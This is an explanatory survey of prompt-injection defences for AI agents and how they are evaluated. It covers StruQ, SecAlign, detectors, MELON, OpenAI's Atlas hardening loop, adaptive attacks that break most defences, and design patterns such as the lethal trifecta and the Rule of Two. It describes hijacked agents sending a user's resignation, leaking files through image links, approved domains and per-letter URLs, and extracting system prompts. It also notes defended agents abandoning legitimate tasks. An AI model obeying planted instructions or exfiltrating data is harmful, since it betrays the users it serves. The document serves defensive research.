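Adversarial fine-tuning is further training on examples that contain attacks. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines it with ordinary code that keeps instructions and data apart. The application supplies the instructions and data separately, and the code deletes any copy of its reserved separators from the data. It repeats this until none remains, because deleting one copy can join the two halves of another. It then uses the separators to join the instructions and data. An attacker therefore cannot forge an exact separator, but can still write an instruction in plain words.

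Training teaches the model what the separators mean. About half of the examples are clean. In most of the others, the data contains a second instruction, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. The correct output is always the answer to the developer's instruction.

StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. It was much less effective against a program that optimised the attack text using the model's gradients, which show how changes to the text affect the output. On Llama, StruQ reduced this attack's success rate only from 97% to 58%.

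Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to StruQ's training objective. For an input *x* that contains an injection, StruQ minimises

loss = −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*)

where *y*₁ is the answer to the developer's instruction. This makes the right answer more likely. A classifier with two labels would then have to make the wrong one less likely, but a language model can give countless different answers, so *y*₂, the answer to the injection, may remain likely too. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers and teaches the model to prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the researchers know which instruction they planted.

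Reported success rates for attacks against SecAlign were 0% for handwritten attacks and mostly below 10% for optimised ones. The rates for optimised attacks were less than a quarter of those against StruQ. SecAlign's training data contained only two simple types of attack, so the researchers concluded that its protection extended to unfamiliar types. The later adaptive tests did not support this conclusion.

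### How training affects ordinary tasks

A model that has learned to distrust instructions in outside text may also ignore useful ones. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The website sends a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The undefended model finds the code and completes the change, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. Training on attacks often penalises a model for following directions in tool results and seldom rewards it for following legitimate ones. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, lowered the open model Gemma's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks by 7 percentage points.

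To avoid this loss, Dhouib and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher invents tasks that require following legitimate guidance from a tool, solves them, and writes injections to insert in the tool results. A second copy, the student, then sees either the clean or the injected version and learns to predict what the teacher predicted on the clean one. At each token, training minimises

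*D*(*q* ‖ *p*)

where *q* is the teacher's probability distribution over the next token, *p* is the student's, and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two match. On Gemma, this method reduced attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% and cost one percentage point on ordinary tasks. Dhouib and colleagues used only fixed attacks, so the result says little about an attacker who adapts to the defence.

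### Separate detectors

A detector labels incoming text as clean or malicious, usually before the main model acts on it. Many detectors are small language models trained on ordinary text mixed with known attacks. Developers can add or replace a detector without changing the main model. The detector scores each text and flags it if the score reaches a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

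When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one email in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million emails, the results would be:

| | Emails | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

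Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, which is 0.94%, or about one in 106. Five attacks also get through. In general,

share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the share of items that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless email in 10,500. But if one item in 100 were malicious, the same detector's alarms would be real 49% of the time. A detector is therefore easier to use on a channel that attracts many attacks than on everything a company receives.

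Measured false alarm rates vary widely. Zhu and colleagues found that a detector built on the small language model DeBERTa raised false alarms on 62% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. GPT-4o, used as a detector, raised none but missed at least a fifth of attacks. Even zero false alarms in 97 tasks proves little, because a detector with a true rate of 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may eventually abandon a detector that raises many false alarms.

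### Checks with a hidden signal

Known-answer detection checks a piece of text for injected instructions by testing it on a spare model. The detector asks this model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model does not return the key, the text has probably hijacked it. DataSentinel improves the test by training the spare model to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between two steps. The first finds injections that could mislead the main model while the spare model still returns the key. The second adjusts the spare model so that those injections stop it from returning the key.

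Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel raises almost no false alarms and misses at most 7% of attacks, compared with up to 21% for the earlier method. Each check requires an extra model call. DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker wants the system to do its usual task but get the wrong result, such as labelling a spam message as harmless. For example, a CV full of false claims might raise a candidate's score without containing any rival instruction for the spare model to follow.

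MELON instead detects attacks from the agent's behaviour. A hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text and hardly on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the request with a neutral task such as summarising those results. For example, a user might ask for tomorrow's appointments when a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. If both runs try to email the stranger, MELON stops the agent before the email is sent. It compares the meaning of the two tool calls, so they need not match exactly.

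Zhu and colleagues compared several defences on GPT-4o, averaging the attack results over four types of attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Delimiters | 82.5% | 69.8% | 13.4% |
| Repeated request | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| DeBERTa detector | 38.1% | 21.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o as detector | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
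| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MELON and repeated request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The detectors and MELON all end the agent's task when they raise an alarm, so even a correct alarm leaves the user's work unfinished. MELON also roughly doubles the cost of model calls. Its nine false alarms all involved users who had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as security risks, but the task also goes unfinished for a user whose to-do list is harmless. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can miss attacks that work through the agent's written reply, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 successful ones that Zhu and colleagues examined.

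The paper's subtitle calls MELON a "provable" defence. The proof covers an extended version that averages the results of *n* masked runs. If harmless actions have an average similarity score of μ, below the alarm threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²)

With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average score of 0.3, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.03%. A similar bound applies to missing an attack whose average score is above the threshold. Both bounds assume that the runs make independent errors, but an attacker could fool all 100 runs at once with text that makes the model behave differently whenever the user's real request is missing.

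He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that marking, detectors, hidden signals and attack training are all flawed because they depend on whether outside text looks or behaves like a known injection, and the attacker can reword that text. The user's request does not change, so the team trained models to reason at each step about whether the next action follows from it. They also rewarded their simulated attacker for finding new types of attack. On two small open models, six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on average, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time.

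### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

Developers of commercial agents can repeat this kind of training as new attacks appear. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a process for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf:

1. OpenAI trains an LLM to attack the agent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns from its successes and failures.
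2. The attacker tries out each draft in a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It uses this record to revise the draft, often several times.
3. When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that still work.
4. Staff use the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards.
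5. OpenAI releases the retrained agent to users and continues the search. It can also feed in techniques seen in real attacks.

In one case, the attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen the agent, and in December 2025 it released a newly trained version to all Atlas users.

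OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose. OpenAI reports that this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update. He et al. warn that an attacker rewarded only for success may keep exploiting one trick, which would leave the retrained agent exposed to other tricks.

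OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expects the loop to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, check its requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks.

### Why imperfect defences are still useful

Many attackers cannot practise against their target. Someone who plants text on a public web page, for example, may not know which agent will read it or how that agent marks outside text. Tests with fixed attacks reflect the threat from these attackers better than the threat from those who can practise on the same product. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited" because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. David C says that even marking the start and end of outside text with XML tags can help.

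Developers can also combine defences. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, for example, detectors blocked about two thirds of the attempts that would have fooled the model. Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if the same attacks get past both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks worked even against several detectors at once.

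Lists of banned phrases are a particularly weak defence. David C warns against them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He and his colleagues got past detectors with attacks that read like a report of what a team had agreed and contained no command. The lists can also block harmless text, such as a security newsletter that quotes a banned phrase.

David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk. A company that believes the claim may give its agent access to accounts it would otherwise have kept separate, so the next successful attack does more damage.

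## How claims of protection are tested

The same defence can have an attack success rate near zero in one test and above 90% in another, usually because the attackers differ. Many tests use a fixed list of attack texts written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the defended system responds and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

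### What a fixed list measures

Fixed lists of attacks are easy to run, and they let researchers compare results. AgentDojo, for example, includes a template that presents the attacker's goal to the agent as an important instruction. But a detector that has learned the template's wording will block it every time, even if it would miss the same request in other words. Many developers train and test a defence on the same kind of public attacks, so they can get a misleading result without meaning to.

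A low attack success rate sometimes has little to do with the defence being tested. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo's attack template against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, and the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so almost any product would have appeared to work on that model.

Lists of jailbreaks go out of date. AI4I (2026), an Italian AI research institute, tried fixed templates such as encodings and role play about 50,000 times on each of several leading models, and at most 0.2% of the attempts worked. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually succeeded within two revisions. A developer who published only the template results would make these models look almost immune.

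Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Researchers in image recognition had to relearn it after they published many defences against images that fool a classifier, and others broke them with variants of known attacks. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen such defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which suggests that developers may not attack their own defences hard enough.

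### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, brought this kind of testing to language models on a large scale. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference. They attacked twelve defences:

- three that change the prompt: spotlighting, sandwiching, and RPO, which adds optimised text to block jailbreaks;
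- three that train the model: StruQ, MetaSecAlign (a successor to SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks;
- four detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor;
- two that use a hidden signal: DataSentinel and MELON.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. The four families of attack differ in how they produce new texts:

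| Family | How it produces new attacks |
|---|---|
| Gradient | A program calculates from the model's internal values which tokens to change |
| Reinforcement learning | An LLM writes attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that score well |
| Search | An LLM rewrites the best earlier attempts, guided by the system's responses and a second model's marks out of ten |
| Human | People write attacks, watch what the agent does and try again |

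For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose whichever of the four attacks they expected to work best. For each sample, the reinforcement learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts, while the search attack could query the system up to 800 times. More than 500 people took part in the human attack, an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign's reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case the team tried. The table gives some of the search attack's results on AgentDojo. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's template, and "adaptive" is that of the search attack.

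| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
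| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that the attack success rate against spotlighting rose from as low as 1% with a fixed attack template to above 95% with an adaptive attacker. The 1% figure is for MetaSecAlign, a model whose training had already made it resistant to the template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely helped even against the template, and the adaptive attacker typically needed 14 queries to succeed with spotlighting and 13 without it. PIGuard raised the number to 46 and stopped more attacks, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half.

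The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a fixed test could not have distinguished these products, whereas the adaptive attack could. Its results also show that the 90% figure does not hold for every model, since spotlighting and PIGuard each kept the attacker's success rate below 50% on GPT-5 Mini.

MELON defends an agent by comparing its normal run with a second run that has a neutral task. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker unaware of this check succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95% of the time by writing text that changes the agent's behaviour only in the normal run.

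### Limits of the comparison

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. They kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, so the tasks and the definition of success vary between defences. On AgentDojo they used 80 samples and left out the banking tasks. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They consider a defence insecure if a day's work on a cluster of rented processors can break it. A small company that expects only opportunistic attackers may reasonably care more about the cost of an attack.

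Automated attacks can also score highly without revealing much about the defence. Against StruQ, the attacking program raised its score by repeating a word many times, which made the model more likely to print it. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. Even a careful test can show only that a defence is broken, not that it is secure, because a better attacker might succeed where the test failed.

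People were the strongest attackers. Nasr and colleagues could compare the competition's participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search attack had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

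The competition also shows how much a test's result depends on what the tester counts. Between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON, depending on the model. A vendor could truthfully advertise those rates, although participants had found 69 successful injections.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance *p*. In November 2025, Gray Swan's benchmark gave a single-attempt rate of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By the formula, an attacker fails ten times in a row with probability 0.953^10, or 0.62, which leaves a 38% chance of success. The measured rates were lower than the formula predicts:

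| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The attempts were not independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. As an illustration, if attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest, the average success rate would still be 4.7% for a single attempt, but 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Further attempts add little once attacks have succeeded in most of the vulnerable scenarios.

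This does not prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. Anthropic explains in its system card for Opus 4.5 that Gray Swan chose attacks that people had written in its public contests and that worked on several models. Someone who wrote new attacks for Opus 4.5 might break more scenarios, and Anthropic expects that determined attackers would.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an LLM attack a target model for up to 15 rounds and read the target's replies. The target had no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's success rate was 0% to 1% in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15. With a first-round rate of 1%, the formula gives 14%. Rates as close to zero as those in the first round are imprecise, but a result above 14% is what one would expect if the attacker's later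 attempts were better than its first.

Testing a safeguard with repeated attacks can also hide its value or show that it has little. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, as an agent that operates a computer. With extended reasoning, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attack by about a third, from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, however, the safeguards showed no visible benefit. The attacker had succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without them and 92.9% with them. These percentages match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the apparent harm is probably due to a single scenario.

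### Figures for newer models

By July 2026 Anthropic was reporting results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Schneier quotes the rates at which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
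| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time, which implies a 7.2% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts if the attempts are independent. Mythos 5.1, a later model, is Anthropic's most robust to date on this benchmark.

The attack success rates of 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 are not comparable, because the attacks and the number of attempts changed. An apparent rise in the rate can be just as misleading. In Anthropic's computer-use test with extended reasoning, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 even after 200 attempts, while the rate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was the 78.6% mentioned earlier, or 57.1% with safeguards according to VentureBeat. Anthropic had announced that it would build stronger attackers because the existing ones had failed against Opus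 4.5, so Opus 4.6 may well have faced a harder test.

Figures also lose their context when people repeat them. Narisetty and colleagues attribute rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to a test of coding agents, but Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning gave 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200 attempts.

The same caution applies to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what users meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and a new type of attack could succeed where these failed.

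### A cheaper adaptive attacker

The attacks by Nasr and colleagues took expertise and a lot of computing. Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo to be a test that any developer could repeat. Its attacker plants a single text, such as a hotel review, that agents will read while working on different requests. An LLM uses a ranked list of earlier attempts to infer the likely type of defence and write a new version of the text. Its only feedback is the attack's success rate, and it stops after six rounds.

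That was enough to get past some defences that had looked perfect. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with AgentDojo's template to 28.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose only to 4.6%. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using many more queries and the detector's confidence score as feedback. The models and tasks also differed, but part of the gap probably reflects the extra queries and feedback. A company can use the lower figures to think about an outsider with little feedback, and the higher one for an attacker who can buy the same detector and practise against it.

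AutoDojo does not always find the strongest attack. Against some weak defences, it did worse than the fixed template because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new attacks. A sensible test therefore includes the old attacks too.

Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave to outside text. A user might give a new address in full, ask the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file, or tell it to do everything on an online to-do list. With the PIGuard detector on GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to the text. An attacker can add an item to a to-do list that looks like any other, which leaves a detector nothing suspicious to find. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a company whose staff give their agents vague requests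 should expect a higher rate than the published average.

System-level defences generally held up better in these tests, though Narisetty and colleagues point out that the developers of these defences have also tested them mainly against fixed attacks.

### Weak spots that averages hide

Two models with similar average attack success rates can be vulnerable in different scenarios. In the 15-round test by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates the researchers treat as equivalent. But in one of the 21 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 60% of runs against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. With about 15 runs per model in each scenario, these estimates are imprecise, but the plausible range for Opus (36% to 80%) is still entirely above the range for GPT-5.4, which ends at 30%.

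The models' ranking also changed from one scenario to the next. Jain and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the ranking is the same in every scenario and 0 if there is no agreement, and found a value of 0.21. A company choosing a model for one job would learn more from a test on that job than from an overall ranking.

Three attacking LLMs together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A developer who tests with only one attacking model, however long it runs, is likely to miss attacks that another model would find quickly.

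### Attacks that agents see on a page

Agents that browse the web often work from screenshots, which gives attackers another way to attack them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. The pop-up's button leads to a false login page, a request for permissions or a malicious download. The screenshot does not show the button's destination, which is in the page's code. For each page and defence, an LLM had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up's wording and appearance.

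Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. That figure overstates the effect of adaptation, because the original pop-ups already worked about 90% of the time with no defence, and most defences did nothing to stop them. Adaptation made the clearest difference against SnapGuard, a detector on which the success rate for one type of agent rose from 15.9% with the original attacks to 80.6% with the adapted ones. SnapGuard had been reacting mainly to the image's visual complexity, which the attacker could change. All these agents ran on a small open model, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

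Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages. Its failure rate on the original attacks dropped from about 90% to zero. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the detector raised false alarms on 76.7% of them for one type of agent and 38.9% for the other, compared with 1.1% before retraining. The retraining would have looked like a complete success without this test, which showed that the detector had largely learned to flag pop-ups, whether or not they were attacks.

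### When more attack data makes an agent weaker

Developers also train their next model on the attacks they collect, and then advertise the number of attacks. Zorz describes an experiment that shows why that number can mislead. Two programs attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection. They then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks, which they had chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them.

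In the worst case, attacks succeeded in 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on more attacks, and in 11 against the other copy. Chance could explain a gap of that size in such a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

The researchers think the attacking programs kept reusing tricks that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so one program satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. In response, the researchers sorted attacks by technique and rewarded the program for finding a new one. A buyer can therefore learn more from the number of distinct techniques in a test than from the number of attacks, although the count of techniques depends on how the tester sorts the attacks.

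### The test in which only output filtering held

The most favourable result for any defence in 2026 came from a test on a narrow problem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a database access code, into a system prompt and had an LLM try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, building on whatever had come closest to succeeding.

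Most of the defences appeared effective at first. After 25 rounds, sandwiching had leaked at most a fragment of the instructions, but in round 277 it leaked nearly all of them. Other defences that relied on instructions to the model failed between rounds 49 and 247, usually after a long period in which the attack made almost no progress. A test of 25 rounds would have missed all of these failures.

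Output filtering is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In 15,000 attacks, no secret got past the filter, whether it was used alone or with the other defences. The filter does not depend on the model's judgement, so it blocks a reply that contains the secret word for word even if an attacker has persuaded the model to reveal it.

However, the scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets and the instructions, just as the filter did. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it in base64, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and paraphrased secrets, and they did not test conversations in which an attacker builds up context over several messages. The count of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter blocked exact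 copies, which it was almost certain to do, but secrets could still have leaked in other forms.

The method also requires a list of what to protect. A developer knows which passwords are in a system prompt, but an email assistant handles private messages that nobody has listed, and it may have to quote them to their owner. Checking replies for known text would not stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account or giving a false summary. It would not stop most jailbreaks either, because forbidden advice can take many forms. Deep and most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends. Their advice to keep passwords out of prompts is sound even if the experiment is not, because a model cannot reveal a password it never receives.

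### What developers publish

Researchers increasingly expect anyone who claims protection to test it against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and to state how many attempts the attacker had and what feedback it received. The results should include how often attacks succeed after repeated attempts, the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes, and the rate of false alarms. Nasr and colleagues add that developers should try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for outsiders to do so. Anthropic cites their paper in the Opus 4.5 system card, where it warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

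Few companies publish all of this. VentureBeat compared what four of them had released by the end of May 2026:

| | Tests for prompt injection | Rates for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Yes, up to 200 attempts |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | One internal test of connectors to other services, with known attacks | No |
| Google (Gemini 3 models) | None in its model card or safety report | No |
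| Meta (Llama models) | AgentDojo | No |

The table covers only documents released with a model, so it omits research papers such as Google's 2025 account of its adaptive attacks on Gemini. A company may also test more than it publishes. Still, customers could not compare these models using the companies' own figures. The 15-attempt rates for GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark come from the system card of Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, although Gray Swan built the benchmark.

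Anthropic's reporting also has gaps. Its browser test of Opus 4.5 counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, while its coding test counted attempts and scenarios, so the two rates are not comparable. Anthropic used another Claude model to judge whether the browser attacks had worked. It considers this cautious because that model sometimes counts failed attacks as successes but rarely misses successful ones. The Opus 4.5 system card gives attack success rates with and without the added safeguards, but its section on prompt injection gives no false alarm rate, so customers cannot tell how much legitimate work the safeguards interrupt.

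## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

System-level defences are designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the goal that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. An agent built this way can no longer attempt every task, but they think the trade-off is worthwhile because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

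### One email, traced through an assistant

Suppose Nina, who works for a building supplier, has an assistant with three tools. It can read her incoming mail, search her private files and send messages in her name. She asks it to summarise today's mail and answer her colleague Tom's question about a delivery date. Today's mail also includes an email from a stranger, with a planted instruction to find the payroll file and send it to the stranger's address. If the model obeys, the assistant makes these calls:

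```
1  read_mail(today)
2  search_files("delivery date")
3  search_files("payroll")                  <- planted
4  send_message(stranger, payroll file)     <- planted
5  send_message(Tom, delivery date)
```

Nina gets her summary and Tom gets his answer, so neither has reason to suspect calls 3 and 4. A system-level defence blocks one or both of those calls without changing the model, but it usually also blocks something Nina wants.

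### Dropping the agent's privileges

The privilege-drop rule that David C recommends is the strictest of the simple controls for Nina's assistant. A stranger may write to Nina but may not search her files or send messages in her name, so the assistant loses both of those tools once it has read the stranger's email, and calls 3 and 4 fail.

Calls 2 and 5 fail too, so the assistant can still summarise the mail but cannot answer Tom. Handling Tom's email in a separate session would not solve this, because Tom has no right to search Nina's files. Nina has to look up the date herself, or read Tom's question and put it to the assistant as her own request.

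Narisetty and colleagues describe the same idea using a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and may not change anything above it. An agent that has dropped this way can take the more sensitive action only if a trusted source, such as Nina, endorses it.

### The lethal trifecta

Nina may not need to give up so much if her main concern is data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

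Nina's assistant has all three capabilities. Without file search it could not leak the payroll file, but it would still have all three, because her inbox is private too. In Willison's example, the attacker asks for the victim's password-reset emails. Hiding strangers' mail from the assistant would work, but Nina would then have to read all of that mail herself. She could also let the assistant write drafts but not send them, and send them herself.

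Willison prefers to cut off the way out because this usually costs the least usefulness. But developers can overlook a way out. Any tool that requests a web page or an image can carry stolen data in the address it requests. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes several products whose developers had restricted such channels but left a gap:

- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening one sent a request to an outside server. The request could carry links for downloading the user's files.
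- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's own service for developers, and the security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there, into an attacker's account.
- Claude's tool for fetching web pages refused addresses that the model had composed itself, but it followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following them.

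All three leaks used a channel that the rules allowed. Once someone finds such a channel, a developer can close it completely. For example, Anthropic stopped its tool from following links on fetched pages, and rewording the attack cannot reopen that route.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything, for example by getting the assistant to delete Nina's mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening Willison's third condition. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

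- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's own example is an email assistant. Applied to Nina's, the three permitted combinations look like this:

| Properties kept | Restriction | Effect on the attack | What Nina loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | The planted text never reaches the model | Help with mail from new contacts |
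| A and C | The assistant works in a test mailbox with no private data | It has nothing of value to steal | Almost everything, since her real inbox is private |
| A and B | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or waits for a person to check each draft | The message to the stranger does not go out unchecked | Automatic replies to new contacts |

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as human approval. An agent can also change which of these properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

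The last row of the table has a weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against assuming that messages within an organisation are safe, because a planted instruction could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a risky request or ignore a security alert. No data would leave the company, but Tom would receive the attacker's message under Nina's name. Meta accepts that designs that follow its rule can still fail, and recommends using the rule alongside least privilege.

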